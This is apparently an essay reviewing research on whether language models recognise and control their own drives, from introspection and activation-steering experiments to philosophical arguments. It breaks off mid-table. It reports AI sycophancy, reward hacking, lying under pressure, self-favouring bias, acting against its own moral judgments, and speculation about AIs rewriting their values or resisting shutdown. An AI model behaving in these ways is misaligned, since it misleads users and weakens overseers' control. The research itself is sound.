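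These results count against the tangle. The nasty character and the ordinary assistant share one set of weights, and a fairly simple change moves the model from one to the other. But they also give an unflattering picture of recognition. When Wang and colleagues rewarded a different model, o3-mini, for bad answers, its chain of thought sometimes mentioned that it was playing a "bad boy". Putting a name to the character didn't stop it from giving the answers. (Since the training rewarded those answers, it had no reason to build a link that would stop them.)

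*Can Large Language Models Develop Gambling Addiction?* (Lee, Shin and colleagues, 2025) went further and looked for both a direction that moves a drive and one that tracks it. The study gave models $100 and a slot machine that returned an average of 90 cents for each dollar bet, so the sensible choice was to stop immediately. When the small model Llama-3.1-8B had to pick one stake of up to $70 and keep it, it usually stopped after its first loss and went bankrupt in 5% of games. When it could pick a new stake every round under the same limit, including after a loss, it went bankrupt in 85%.

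This is a little like Neil leaving his bank card at home, except that the researchers imposed the restriction. They call the behaviour "addiction-like" because it matches clinical signs such as chasing losses, but they don't claim that a model feels a craving.

Lee and colleagues then examined the activations of Llama and Gemma-2-9B. They built one direction by subtracting the average activations in cautious rounds from those in bold rounds, after adjusting for how much money was left and how long the game had lasted. Adding this direction made the models bet a larger share of their money, and removing it made them bet less. They took a second direction from a readout, a statistical rule that estimated from the activations how aggressively the model was betting. Adding this second direction had no more effect than adding a random one.

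So a network can contain a signal that tracks how riskily it is betting but doesn't set the bet. The evidence for this has limits. On the slot machine, the readout explained only about 17% of the variation in Gemma's betting and 11% in Llama's. Lee and colleagues also took the readout from layer 22, where an earlier attempt at steering had failed to change the bets. They steered successfully only after searching for the group of six layers that worked best.

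The researchers built the readout themselves, and nothing in the experiment shows that the model used the trace or could have reported it. The experiment therefore doesn't establish that the model knew it was gambling recklessly and couldn't stop. By Agolli's distinction, the network contained the information, which is much less than having it available when assessing itself. Wang and colleagues likewise found the toxic persona feature and turned it down from outside the model.

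### Recognition that comes too late

Even where training has linked recognition to action, a model might recognise a drive too late in its computation to use that recognition. Nearly all current language models are transformers, which process each word through a stack of layers in a fixed order. Each layer can use what lower layers have computed for the current word and earlier ones, but never what higher layers have computed.

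Suppose a network with 40 layers leans towards praising the poem in layer 20, and only layer 30 computes that the praise is more than the poem deserves. Layers 31 to 40 can still use this result, and may be able to change the next word. But layer 20 can't use it, now or later in the conversation, unless the model writes something down. If it writes "this is too generous", those words enter at the first layer like any other input, and layer 20 can use them. Korbak and colleagues point out that in a standard transformer, the chain of thought is the only route from later layers back to earlier ones.

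This is one reason a chain of thought could matter for self-control. The model might recognise a drive without writing anything, but writing lets the whole network use that recognition. The results on agreement suggest that the problem is plausible. If the early layers hold only a general signal for agreeing, anything that depends on telling false agreement from honest agreement has to happen in later layers.

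In *Hopping Too Late*, Biran, Gottesman and colleagues (2024) looked for a similar problem with two-step questions. To complete "The spouse of the performer of Imagine is", a model has to identify the performer as John Lennon and then recall his wife. The models usually identified Lennon in early layers and Yoko Ono in later ones. Biran and colleagues took questions that a model got wrong even though it could answer each half separately. They copied a result from a later layer into an earlier one and let the calculation continue from there. In up to 66% of these cases, some choice of layers produced the right answer.

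They concluded that the first step had sometimes finished too late, after the layers that could have used it. The 66% is generous, because a question counted as fixed if any of the many possible pairs of layers worked. *Layer-Order Inversion* (2026) also disputes the explanation, proposing instead that the early layers recall the needed facts too weakly and that copying a later result into them makes up for this. Either way, information can't flow from later layers to earlier ones by itself, because of how transformers are built. The dispute leaves uncertain how often this causes mistakes.

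The limit doesn't apply to every design. Some experimental models feed their activations back in as input instead of writing words. In such a model, a recognition that forms in the late layers could reach the early layers without being written out, though nobody could then read the model's reasoning.

Writing a chain of thought can help a model resist a drive only if the decision is still open while the model writes. *Therefore I am. I Think* (Esakkiraja, Akhiyarov and colleagues, 2026) tested this with two small reasoning models that had to decide whether to use a software tool. Probes predicted the decision with high accuracy before the model had written a word. Steering the models towards or away from using a tool reversed the decision in up to 79% of cases, depending on the model and the test.

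The model's reasoning often followed the steering. In one case, a user asked for the song "Baby Shark", and the only available tool set the volume. Without steering, the model explained that it couldn't play music, but with steering, its reasoning led it to set the volume to 100.

This counts against the hope that writing out a recognition will restrain a drive, since the reasoning here seems to justify the decision more than evaluate it. But the early prediction matched the one at the end of the reasoning only a little over 80% of the time, which for a yes-or-no choice leaves a fair number of cases in which the reasoning may have changed something. The steering also continued while the model was reasoning, so going along with it doesn't show that the model would ignore an ordinary second thought.

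An early decision isn't always bad. *Post-Hoc Reasoning in Chain of Thought* (2026) notes that a model with a confident and correct first answer may do better to keep it than to follow a mistake in its reasoning. In the one model it tested that was trained specifically for reasoning, probes had some success at predicting the answer in advance, but steering mostly failed to change it.

*Why2Speak* (2026) studied a model trained to reason about whether to intervene or hold back, and found that its decision does seem to form during the reasoning. Through most of the reasoning, a probe for the decision did little better than a prediction from the text alone. By the end it scored 0.976, on a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. When the model had to decide without reasoning, a probe scored 0.997 before the model had written anything. So whether deliberation comes before or after the decision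 seems to depend on how developers train and run the model. None of these experiments involved a model reasoning about its own drives, but they suggest that training can leave a decision open long enough for such reasoning to affect it.

### Reflexes first, planning later

Scott Alexander, who writes the blog Astral Codex Ten, conjectures in *Willpower, Human and Machine* that AIs may suffer from weakness of will for much the same reason as people. Evolution gave animals reflexes and drives long before it gave any of them the ability to plan. An AI in training may likewise learn quick tricks for its task first and only later learn to plan. This might explain why the link between recognising a drive and resisting it would be weak.

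At first the new planning ability would do worse than the tricks at most things, so training would favour the tricks whenever the two conflicted. As planning improved, training should give it more control. But this could take a long time, and an AI might keep relying on its reflexes in some situations.

If Alexander is right, a model could plan well, recognise a reflex correctly and still act on it, because training hadn't yet put planning in control in that kind of situation. In the toy model, *g* would vary between situations. A chatbot might resist flattering users when discussing code, where training had often punished empty praise, but give in when discussing poetry.

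Schmied and colleagues found a reflex-like habit in the smallest Gemma 2 model. When the record of a game showed the same button pressed many times, the model kept pressing it in 96% of cases, even when the reward was poor. The largest model did so in only 14%. They think the habit comes from training on text prediction, in which continuing a pattern is usually right. This fits the conjecture only loosely. The largest model was still greedy, and although it differed from the smallest in size, nobody showed that it had a planner in control.

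Alexander isn't sure that his story is true even of people, and a language model may have no separate planner. He also thinks weakness of will would be temporary, and that single-minded AIs will probably come eventually. Until then, an AI too weak-willed to keep its good resolutions might also fail to carry out a dangerous plan.

### Nothing to resist

A stronger will would not help a model resist a drive that none of its preferences opposed. Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares raise this problem in *Reflection and Self-Modification Make It All Harder*, part of the online supplement to their book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. They argue that an AI reflecting on its preferences has to judge them by the preferences it already has.

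Their example is an AI that wants to bake cheesecakes 300 metres tall. If it examines this preference, it will notice that having it leads to more giant cheesecakes, so by its own standards the preference is fine. If the AI also keeps making bad predictions about biology experiments, it will probably want to fix that, because almost any goal is easier to reach with accurate predictions. People may see both as defects, but the AI would see only the bad predictions that way.

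This AI would be like Frankfurt's willing addict. Even perfect insight into its drive would only help it bake cheesecakes. This argument is separate from the one about shared weights, and would also apply to an AI with a completely independent controller, because the controller would want cheesecakes too.

In *Won't AIs fix their own flaws as they get smarter?*, Yudkowsky and Soares accept that present AIs can't rewrite themselves at will, but they expect later AIs to be able to, and to fix whatever they count as flaws. An AI might remove something people would like it to keep. For example, an AI that has an impulse of curiosity but isn't fond of it could replace the impulse with a calculation of how much new information is worth.

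An obvious reply is that people also judge their drives by the values they already have, and still condemn many of them, as unwilling addicts do. An agent with several preferences can use some of them to criticise others. Yudkowsky and Soares don't deny this. They imagine an AI whose drive to encourage users' delusions conflicts with its drive to make things up, and argue that it would settle the conflict by other preferences that may be just as strange. On their view, an AI could recognise a drive and resist it, but it wouldn't have much reason to resist the drives that people object to unless training had happened to give it one.

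Joe Carlsmith, a philosopher, thinks training may well have done so. He discusses the book in an essay from his series *How do we solve the alignment problem?*, written shortly before he joined Anthropic, which makes Claude. Yudkowsky and Soares often compare training to evolution, which made people want sex and children but not to spread their genes as widely as possible. Carlsmith points out that evolution couldn't have aimed people at that goal directly, because until recently nobody had the concept. A language model learns concepts such as honesty and helpfulness from human writing before its developers start training it to be honest, which makes it likelier that honesty will become one of its motives.

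Carlsmith admits that a model can understand honesty without caring about it. He finds some reassurance in how well training in good behaviour has carried over to new situations, and complains that people who treat a chatbot's bad behaviour as evidence often ignore its good behaviour. But good behaviour in ordinary situations is weaker evidence of how a model would judge its own drives if it could change them.

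His other reply is that an AI can be safe without having exactly the right values. It mainly needs to be unwilling to do certain things, such as deceive people or resist being shut down. He compares this to a person who won't tell a lie now even to avoid telling five later. She refuses because she sees that what she would be saying is a lie, and she isn't trying to minimise the number of lies in the world.

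An AI like this could resist a drive without disapproving of its goal. It might want the giant cheesecake and still refuse to steal the flour. This takes less self-knowledge than Yudkowsky and Soares's argument requires, because the AI only has to recognise that the action is theft, not reject the desire behind it. Carlsmith warns that a capable AI that wants something badly enough may find a way to get it that its rules don't cover. He thinks AIs' motives will probably remain strange in important ways, and that relying on such motives in AIs smarter than people would be extremely dangerous.

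The flattering chatbot is a harder case for both sides than the cheesecake baker. Its training text included many warnings against flatterers, so it has the concept it would need to condemn its own drive. But if its raters preferred flattering answers, training rewarded it for praising people while also teaching it to speak well of honesty. Its current preferences may then include both flattery and honesty, and neither argument shows which it would use to judge the other.

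## Can a language model recognise and control its own internal states?

A chatbot that favours both flattery and honesty can use its preference for honesty to resist flattering people only if something in it represents the tendency to flatter as its own. Asking it whether it flatters people is a poor test, because its answer may only repeat what its training text says about chatbots. Researchers have therefore looked for questions about itself that a model could answer correctly only by drawing on its own weights or activations.

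### Describing a trained disposition

One way to test whether a model can recognise its own dispositions is to give it one that nobody has described to it. In *Tell Me About Yourself*, Betley and colleagues (2025) trained models on examples of a particular behaviour, such as writing computer code with security holes, without including any description of the behaviour. When asked about themselves, the models could often describe it. For example, a model that had learned to write insecure code said its code was insecure. Researchers call this behavioural self-awareness.

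*Consciousness with the Serial Numbers Filed Off* (DeTure, 2026) summarises a finding that models made broadly malicious by narrow training rated themselves as more harmful, and that their ratings shifted back when further training corrected their behaviour.

These descriptions must depend on something the training changed, but the models may not have produced them by examining their own dispositions. Wang and colleagues found that narrow training on bad answers can move a model towards a nasty character. If that happened here, the same change could produce both the bad code and the unflattering self-description, since such a character would describe itself that way. The description would still correctly represent the drive as the model's own, which is all that recognition requires. But it would be weaker evidence about whether the model could recognise a drive that isn't part of a character.

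### Noticing an injected concept

Lindsey (2026), in *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models*, tested whether models can recognise something in their activations at the time. The experiment on Anthropic's Claude models went roughly as follows:

1. Record the model's activations as it reads "Tell me about bread", and subtract its average activations for the same request about other words. The result is a direction that stands for bread.
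2. Tell the model that researchers can inject thoughts into its activations, and ask whether it detects one.
3. On some trials, add the bread direction to the activations while the model answers. On others, add nothing.
4. Count a success only if the model reports an injected thought before mentioning bread, and then identifies it correctly.

The order matters in step 4 because a model that has already started writing about bread could infer the injection from its own text, as any reader could. Lindsey requires a self-report to be accurate and to depend causally on the state it describes, without relying on the model's earlier words. He also requires the model to represent the state as its own, not merely to have an impulse to say "bread". He admits that his experiments give only indirect evidence of this.

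Claude Opus 4.1 succeeded on about 20% of trials with the best layer and strength of injection, and it raised no false alarms in 100 trials without an injection. The injections didn't make it more likely to say yes to unrelated questions, so it wasn't just becoming agreeable. Lindsey also tested whether it might be claiming to detect a thought only as a way to bring up the injected concept, such as bread. When Lindsey invited it to name any concept if it detected nothing, it still succeeded on 18% of 50 trials.

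In some failed trials, the injected concept influenced the model's words without the model recognising the influence. After an injection of "ocean", it denied detecting anything and added that the ocean "remains calm and undisturbed". Very strong injections made the model talk about the concept and ignore the question. In an ordinary conversation, the model gets no warning that a drive may be acting on it. When Lindsey likewise didn't explain that he might inject a thought, and asked only whether the model was experiencing anything unusual, just 2 of 50 answers suggested that it had noticed.

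Another of Lindsey's experiments tested whether a model recognises an action as its own. He put an out-of-place word such as "bread" into the model's reply and asked whether the model had meant to say it. Normally the model called it an accident. If he injected the direction for "bread" into the model's activations from before the word, the model tended to accept the word as intended. So its answer depended partly on its earlier activations, and he could fool it by changing them.

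That result may not extend to other kinds of model. *Did I See It or Think It?* (2026) describes a similar test on a model that handles pictures as well as text. The injection didn't reliably change which description the model accepted as intended. The model's answers mostly followed what was in the picture.

### How the detection works

*Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness* (2026) traces this ability inside open models, mainly Google's Gemma 3 27B, using 500 concepts. Some features in the later layers, which the paper calls gates, push the model towards answering "No" by default. Features in the layers just after an injection, called evidence carriers, respond to it and weaken the gates. If they weaken the gates enough, the model answers "Yes". Different concepts activate different evidence carriers, but these carriers all act on a common set of gates.

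Naming the concept depends largely on other mechanisms in later layers, so a network can detect that its activations are unusual without identifying the concept.

The ability to detect injected thoughts seems to come from post-training. Before post-training, Gemma reported detecting a thought on 42.3% of trials without an injection and about as often on trials with one, so its answers didn't distinguish between the two. In OLMo, another family of models, the ability appeared only after training on pairs of better and worse answers, and training to imitate good answers wasn't enough to produce it.

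Post-training also seems to hide some of this ability. When the researchers removed a direction associated with refusing requests, Gemma's detection rate rose from 10.8% to 63.8%, while false alarms rose from 0% to 7.3%. The share of injections it both detected and named correctly rose from 4.6% to 24.1%. This is probably because developers train models to deny having thoughts or inner states, which makes them deny an injection even when the network has registered it.

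DeTure's survey of 115 models shows how much a model's denials of preferences or experience can vary. The models chose a writing task for their own enjoyment, did it, and then described the quality of their thinking. Kimi-K2.5 made such denials in 2.5% of its first answers and 100% of its last. Nobody knows whether the models have any experience to deny, so DeTure goes too far in treating the denials as false reports that developers have trained in. Still, it seems unwise to take either answer as a reading of the model's internal state.

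A model that detected every injection might still not recognise its own drives. The evidence carriers respond to disturbances, and an injection is a disturbance from outside. A tendency to flatter is part of how the network normally runs, so the evidence carriers might never respond to it.

### Predicting one's own behaviour

*Strangers to Themselves* tests how well language models know their own ordinary dispositions. Its nine evaluations cover behaviours including sycophancy, reward hacking (getting a high score by cheating) and lying under pressure. The researchers measured how often each of twelve model versions, from six laboratories, behaved in a certain way under different conditions, and then asked it to predict those rates.

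In the sycophancy evaluation, for instance, each condition is an academic subject, and the rate is how often the model abandons a correct answer when the user pushes back. The score is the correlation between the predicted and actual rates, where 1 is a perfect linear match and 0 is no linear relationship. Llama-3.3-70B predicted a rate of 0% for every subject, so it earned no credit for identifying where it is most likely to give in.

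The important comparison was with a question that left the model out. The researchers asked the same models what "capable AI agents in general" would do:

| What the model saw | Prediction about itself | Prediction about AI agents in general |
|---|---|---|
| A description of the situation | 0.04 | 0.16 |
| The exact test questions | 0.24 | 0.28 |

When all the models saw the test questions, other models' answers about *themselves* predicted a model's behaviour better than its own answers did (0.35 against 0.24). A model also showed no special insight when given records of its own measured behaviour under other conditions. It scored 0.19, while a separate model, Claude Sonnet 4, scored 0.28 from the same records.

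If all the models behaved alike, general knowledge of AI would be as good as self-knowledge. They nearly did on the capability evaluation, where only about 4% of the reliable variation was specific to a model. But on evaluations of whether models follow policies while acting as agents, that share was as high as 97%. Self-knowledge could therefore, at least in principle, have added something to general knowledge, but the models mostly lacked it.

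The models consistently gave lower rates of harmful behaviour when asked about "you" than when asked about AI agents in general, by about 15 percentage points. The most recent and capable models were better at predicting how AI assistants behave, but no better at identifying what was distinctive about themselves.

Training a model on its own record also changed the behaviour it was learning to predict, so the model was partly describing how it used to behave.

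### How both results can hold

These results don't contradict Betley and colleagues, because they are about a different kind of knowledge. A model that has learned to be reckless could correctly call itself reckless without knowing whether it is worse with money or with medicines. *Strangers to Themselves* mainly tests whether a model knows how its behaviour varies between conditions. A model that knew its overall average rate and predicted that rate for every condition would score zero.

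The drives that would be most useful for a model to recognise may be among the hardest for it to report. Betley and colleagues trained models to behave in a distinctive way, so a model's description of that behaviour stood out from what it would say about AI in general. A description of ordinary flattery would stand out less, because other chatbots flatter too, and post-training also teaches a model to describe itself favourably.

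Lindsey's experiment is different again because the injected concept is in the model's activations when it answers. A question about how often a model would give in to a user concerns a conversation that hasn't happened, so there is no active drive for the model to notice. A model might still be able to notice flattery while flattering someone, but none of these experiments tested that.

### Showing a model its own activations

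In neurofeedback, people can learn to change their brain activity by getting feedback on it. In some experiments, a person in a scanner tries to make a circle bigger. A computer sets the circle's size from a pattern in the person's brain activity, but nobody tells the person what the pattern is.

Ji-An, Xiong and colleagues (2025), in *Language Models Are Capable of Metacognitive Monitoring and Control of Their Internal Activations*, adapted this to language models:

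1. The model reads a sentence in which someone describes doing or intending something, either moral or immoral.
2. The researchers average the model's activations over the sentence and measure how far they lie along a chosen direction.
3. They turn this measurement into a label, 0 or 1, and show it to the model next to the sentence.
4. After many such pairs, up to 256 in the tests of control, the model either predicts the label of a new sentence or tries to produce activations that would earn a given label.

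Llama 3.1 8B got better at both tasks as it saw more examples. It did best with a direction that separated moral from immoral sentences, and worse with directions that had no clear meaning, especially those that accounted for little of the variation in its activations. Its predictions were also much less accurate than those an ideal observer of the activations could have made, so even on the generous reading, a model can report only some of what goes on inside it.

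*Indications of Belief-Guided Agency and Meta-Cognitive Monitoring in Large Language Models* (Steinmetz Yalon, Goldstein and colleagues, 2026) used a similar method to study conflicts between possible answers. For example, a prompt might claim that New York is the capital of France and then ask for the capital. The researchers measured how easily they could decode "Paris" and "New York" from the activations while the model reasoned. Strengthening one candidate made the model choose it in about 67% to 85% of cases. After seeing labelled examples, models could often predict which candidate was dominant, with accuracy well above chance.

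Two candidate answers competing to determine what the model does are closer to a conflict of drives than the injected concept "bread" is. But they are answers to a question of fact, and predicting which is ahead isn't the same as changing the outcome.

### Could it be pattern matching?

Aoki, Takatsuki and colleagues object in *In-Context Neurofeedback* (2026) that a model could pass Ji-An and colleagues' test of control without any access to its activations. Suppose the examples give label 1 to sentences about helping people and 0 to sentences about harming them. Asked to imitate label 1, the model writes that kindness is always worthwhile, as anyone who had read the examples could. Its activations then move in the moral direction because it is writing about kindness.

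Ji-An and colleagues also ran a version in which they supplied the final sentence themselves. Aoki and colleagues reply that the model might still plan a sentence of the requested kind while processing the supplied one, which could shift its activations.

Their own experiment gives the model nothing to imitate. The model has to repeat one fixed sentence for 50 turns, and after each turn it is given a score from 0 to 100, which it must try to maximise. The score is computed from the model's activations, but the model isn't told how. In some sessions, activations typical of positive sentences raise the score, and in others they lower it. If the model can control its activations, they should end up different in the two kinds of session.

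Of 120 comparisons across four models, 45 showed a statistically significant difference in the right direction. These clustered in one dataset and one model, and every effect was smaller than half a standard deviation. In the sentiment test, a middle layer's activations drifted towards the positive whichever direction earned points, and even when the scores were random. Aoki and colleagues conclude that the models showed no reliable control, but point out that failing this test doesn't prove a model lacks the ability.

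Their results also don't show that pattern matching explains the earlier success. *Cross-Model In-Context Neurofeedback Reveals (Limited) Activation Control in LLMs* (Baldelli, Kozierok and colleagues, 2026) tested whether it does by separating the model that writes from the model whose activations produce the score. If a model uses access to its own activations, it should be better at moving its own score than another equally skilled model.

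The study used 42 measurements of activations, most chosen to be hard to guess from the text. When the models could write freely, Gemma-4-31B moved its own scores by 24 points and Qwen3.5-27B moved its own by 11, where ordinary sentences cover a range of about 100 points. But both models moved other models' scores by similar amounts, so much of their success seems to come from knowing how to choose sentences.

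Baldelli and colleagues then held the sentence fixed for 30 turns, as Aoki and colleagues had. They supplied the sentence themselves, so the model wrote nothing and could affect its score only through how it processed the same words. The effect they measured was

effect = (*R*ₘₐₓ − *C*ₘₐₓ) − (*R*ₘᵢₙ − *C*ₘᵢₙ),

where *R* is the average reading when the model sees its real scores, *C* is the average when it sees random ones, and the subscripts mark whether the instruction was to maximise or minimise the score. To take invented numbers, suppose the readings under "maximise" are 53 with real scores and 52 with random ones, and under "minimise" they are 51 and 51.5. The effect is then 1 − (−0.5), or 1.5 points. Any drift that is the same under both instructions cancels out.

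By this measure, three of the ten models showed some control. The effect was 1.8 points in Qwen3.5-27B, 1.1 in Qwen3.6-27B and 0.4 in Gemma-4-31B. Any effect in the other seven was at most 0.2 points. Telling the two Qwen models how the score worked made no difference.

The averages cover 40 sentences and all 42 measurements, so chance is an unlikely explanation. But Baldelli and colleagues admit they can't rule out that random scores affect a model differently depending on whether it is trying to raise or lower them. They also don't know how the scores change the activations.

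If the effect is real, it is tiny compared with what a model can do by choosing its words. Gemma moved its scores by 24 points when it could write and by less than half a point when it couldn't. A model may control its activations best by writing something and then reading it.

### Thinking of bread on request

Models do much better when someone tells them what to think about. Lindsey asked models to copy out a sentence while thinking about an unrelated word, such as "aquariums", or while *not* thinking about it. Both instructions contain the word, so its presence can't explain a difference between them. The activations lay further along the direction for aquariums when the model was told to think about them than when it was told not to, but even then they lay further along it than with no mention of aquariums. Promising a reward for thinking about the word had a similar effect to asking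 directly. *Did I See It or Think It?* reports the same contrast between "imagine" and "do not think about" instructions for nearly all the concepts tested while a model processed a picture.

*Measuring Activation Control in Large Language Models* (Kowalski, Fonseca Rivera and colleagues, 2026) reports this test on 25 open models. Every model could strengthen a concept's activation on request, and nearly all could set it to a requested intensity from one to four. They could also concentrate it in one part of the sentence, most reliably the end, but none could confine it to a particular layer.

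Bigger and newer models weren't generally better at controlling their activations. On an overall score from 0 to 1, the models ranged from 0.059 to 0.538, and the best was Llama 3.1 8B, one of the smaller and older ones. Two OLMo models started between 0.09 and 0.23 and rose to about 0.4 during training, although no stage of training was designed to teach this control.

Gemma 3 27B could also keep a concept active while factoring polynomials, but its control weakened as the problems got harder and its factoring accuracy fell from 96% to 11%. On the hardest problems, the effect was no longer clearly above zero.

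Suppression was more limited. Most models told not to think about bread could reduce the concept to the level it had with no instruction, but not below it. The test didn't leave them much to suppress, because one of the sentences they copied, about finding a seat on a crowded bus, had nothing to do with bread. Keeping bread out of the activations while copying a sentence about a bakery would be more like resisting a drive.

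In all these experiments, the instruction also came from someone other than the model. A model could in principle give itself an instruction in its chain of thought, such as "don't think about pleasing him". But in some models, naming the thought to avoid would partly activate it.

### What a model can put into words

Control seems to work better for some internal states than for others. Gurnee, Sofroniew and colleagues' *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* (2026) proposes that models can report and deliberately change only a small, special set of them. The researchers looked for this set in Claude with a tool they call the Jacobian lens. For each layer ℓ, it calculates

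*J*(ℓ) = average of ∂*h*(final, *t*′) / ∂*h*(ℓ, *t*).

Here *h*(ℓ, *t*) stands for the activations at layer ℓ on word *t*, and *t*′ is the same word or a later one. The formula measures how a small change at layer ℓ affects the final layer, from which the model produces its next word. Averaging over a thousand texts picks out patterns that make the model more likely to say a particular word in general, not just in one conversation. The researchers call the space of these patterns the J-space.

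Anthropic's summary of its research, *A global workspace in language models* (2026), describes a test of whether Claude's reports come from the J-space. Researchers asked Claude to think of a sport silently and then name it. The pattern for "soccer" was active before Claude answered. When the researchers replaced it with an equally strong pattern for "rugby", Claude named rugby. The report therefore depended on the pattern. If the pattern had only reflected a choice made elsewhere, replacing it wouldn't have changed the answer.

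Claude could also change the J-space on request. When asked to work out 3² − 2 in its head while copying a sentence about a painting, the pattern for "nine" appeared, followed in later layers by "seven". Claude had trouble changing patterns outside the J-space. The J-space accounts for under 10% of the network's activity and has no more than a few dozen concepts active at once.

When Claude was told not to think of something, the concept was weaker than when Claude was told to think of it, but much stronger than when nobody had mentioned it. The patterns for "damn" and "failure" often appeared alongside it. Anthropic interprets this as Claude recognising its own lapse. That may be right, although people in Claude's training text also tend to write "damn" after a failure.

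Another experiment suggests what could happen if a model recognised a drive in this way. The researchers gave Claude a passage in Spanish and replaced the pattern for "Spanish" in its J-space with the one for "French". When questioned, Claude said the passage was in French and named Victor Hugo, instead of García Márquez, as a famous author who wrote in that language. But when it had to continue the passage, it still wrote fluent Spanish.

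Claude could thus confidently misreport the language it was reading and still perform a well-practised skill correctly, because the skill didn't use that report. Flattery may work the same way. If so, a chatbot could have "flattery" in its J-space and report it accurately, but the processing that produces the praise might never use that J-space content. A chatbot that has to reason about whether a poem is good might be different, because Claude's performance on multi-step problems collapsed when the researchers removed the contents of its J-space.

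## Does a language model that recognises a bad disposition act better?

In late April 2025, OpenAI updated GPT-4o, the model then behind ChatGPT, and users soon complained that it praised almost anything they told it. The model flattered vulnerable people even though it could explain, when asked, why doing so is wrong.

This looks like akrasia, but there are simpler explanations. The model may have been unable to avoid flattery once a conversation was under way. It may have been able to avoid it but had no motive to, like the contented smoker. Or its explanation of flattery may have been like the drunk man's verses of Empedocles, approved words it had learned to produce, with no influence on its other replies.

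These explanations predict different things. A model that lacks the ability to stop should keep failing even when it has a good reason to stop. If it lacks only a motive, an instruction or a reward should be enough to stop it. If the approved words play no part in producing its behaviour, getting the model to write them more often shouldn't change what it does. Several experiments bear on these predictions, though mostly with dispositions other than flattery.

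### Asking a model to be fair

The simplest way to try to get a model to resist one of its dispositions is to ask it to. Lehr, Cipperman and Banaji (2025), in *Extreme Self-Preference in Language Models*, tried this with self-preference, the tendency to favour oneself and anything connected with oneself. They gave models a list of pleasant and unpleasant words and asked them to write one of two names, such as GPT or Gemini, after each. On ChatGPT's public website, GPT-4o sorted about 98% of the words in its own favour when the rival was Gemini.

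The preference vanished when the researchers used GPT-4o through OpenAI's API, where nothing identified the model. Adding one line that identified it as ChatGPT restored the preference, and a line that falsely identified it as Gemini reversed the preference almost completely. So information about the model's own identity, whether true or false, switched the bias on. Even without a name, the models tended to pair pleasant words with "me", so the name probably directs an existing preference towards a particular model.

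Lehr and colleagues then had GPT-4o and Gemini 2.0 Flash rate job candidates, security software and medical chatbots. A candidate might have praised one model and dismissed another. The ratings favoured whatever was connected with the model's supposed identity 65.6% of the time. When the researchers repeated half of these tests with an instruction to be neutral and unbiased, the figure was 64.9%. On the word task, the instruction left Gemini's bias unchanged and reduced GPT-4o's very slightly.

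The instruction gave the models little help in correcting themselves, so this result doesn't show that they couldn't. They were asked to be fair but weren't told that they favoured themselves. This gave them a reason to correct the bias but didn't make them aware of it, and Wilson and Brekke say people need both to correct a bias. The models also rated each candidate separately, and the bias shows up only when the scores are compared. When GPT-4o believed it was ChatGPT, it gave a candidate who praised GPT an average of 5.17 on a seven-point scale, and one who praised Gemini 4.98.

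Lehr and colleagues take the failure of the instruction as evidence that the models weren't just playing a part, since a model playing its assigned part should have become unbiased. That doesn't seem to follow, because a model could play an unbiased ChatGPT that sincerely thinks well of ChatGPT. To test the effect of recognition, the researchers would have had to tell the models which way they were biased.

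### Catching a mistake in the middle of an answer

An instruction to be fair comes before the model starts to answer. In *Endogenous Resistance to Activation Steering in Language Models*, McKenzie, Pepper and colleagues (2026) tested whether models can recover from being pushed off topic while they answer. They asked models to explain everyday and technical subjects, and added a direction for an unrelated topic to the activations at every word. They set the strength of the added direction so that first attempts averaged about 30 out of 100.

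In one case, the researchers asked Llama-3.3-70B how to calculate probabilities while pushing it towards the topic of body positions. It began with standing, sitting and lying down, wrote that it had made a mistake, and started again. Another model scored the first attempt 0 and the second 75. The second attempt was still not quite right, because it brought in a law of optics.

Llama-3.3-70B restarted in 7.4% of 4,877 answers, and it both restarted and did better in 3.8% of all answers. The four smaller models did both in less than 1%. There were no restarts in 7,892 trials without the push.

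This is a form of synchronic control, because the model recovers while the push continues. But the researchers supplied the push, so recovering from it is more like withstanding an outside force than resisting a craving of one's own.

The model seems to do much of its noticing by reading the answer so far. When researchers gave it the beginning of an off-topic answer without the push, it corrected itself in 7% to 13.5% of cases, and about 95% of those corrections worked. With the push, it corrected itself in only 2% to 3% of cases, and about half of those corrections worked. So the push made the model worse at both noticing the mistake and correcting it, much as the pessimist about shared weights would expect.

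Reading is only part of the explanation. Under the same push, a real restart improved the text that followed about twice as much as an on-topic passage of the same length did. The researchers found 26 features in the activations that distinguished answers that fitted the question from those that didn't. Switching these off reduced the share of answers with a restart by about a quarter, from 7.4% to 5.5%, while switching off random features had no such effect. First attempts were no worse with the features off, so the features seem to contribute to starting again rather than to answering well in general. Only about half of them were more active when the answer was off topic, so they can't all serve to detect off-topic answers.

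An instruction helped much more here than with self-preference. Llama-3.3-70B restarted in 31.7% of answers and improved in 14.8% when the prompt told it to stop and get back on track if it noticed itself going off topic. So it must have been able to recover in many cases where it normally wouldn't have tried. But the share of restarts that helped stayed at about half. McKenzie and colleagues caution that the prompt may only have made phrases like "wait" more likely, without engaging any internal monitor.

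They also trained a smaller model, Llama-3.1-8B, on invented examples of self-correction. It began to restart more often, but its restarts were no more successful. This is fairly good evidence that a model can learn to sound as if it is correcting itself without getting better at correcting its mistakes.

### Judging one way and acting another

A model that restarts is responding to a mistake it has already made. In other experiments, a model works out the right thing to do and then does something else. When the largest Gemma 2 model reasoned correctly in Schmied and colleagues' button game, it made the best choice only 21% of the time.

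The model seems to have been able to use what it knew. When the researchers had it try every button at the start, it did nearly as well as the best standard method for the rest of the game. It mainly lacked a tendency to press buttons it hadn't tried. The researchers could create this tendency through training, where a bonus for each new button raised the share of buttons tried from about 50% to 70%. That looks more like a missing motive than a missing ability. But they measured the gap between reasoning and choice in the largest model and trained only the two smaller ones, so it is less certain that training would close that gap.

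Reblitz-Richardson looked for the same pattern in moral choices, such as Dana's choice of whether to falsify the hospital's waiting times. In 19% of the scenarios where OLMo-3-7B's own choices showed some sign of temptation, the model usually took an action it had judged wrong. The figure was 10% without the incentive and 58% with an explicit order to do the wrong thing. Because of how Reblitz-Richardson selected the scenarios, 19% doesn't measure how often the model does wrong in general.

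A finer measure uses the probability that the model gives to the wrong option. The effect of pressure on the judgment-action gap is

*E* = (*p*(act) − *p*(judge)) under pressure − (*p*(act) − *p*(judge)) without pressure.

For OLMo-3 in the tempting scenarios, this is (0.44 − 0.26) − (0.28 − 0.16), or about 0.06. Two thirds of the gap (0.12 of 0.18) therefore existed with nothing at stake. Some of that may come from the format, since the model reasoned only before judging.

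### What post-training changes

To compare five models, Reblitz-Richardson had each of them both judge and act by giving a single letter, in 586 scenarios that nobody had selected for temptation. The effects of pressure were much smaller:

| Model | Who post-trained it | Effect of pressure on the gap, in percentage points | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|---|
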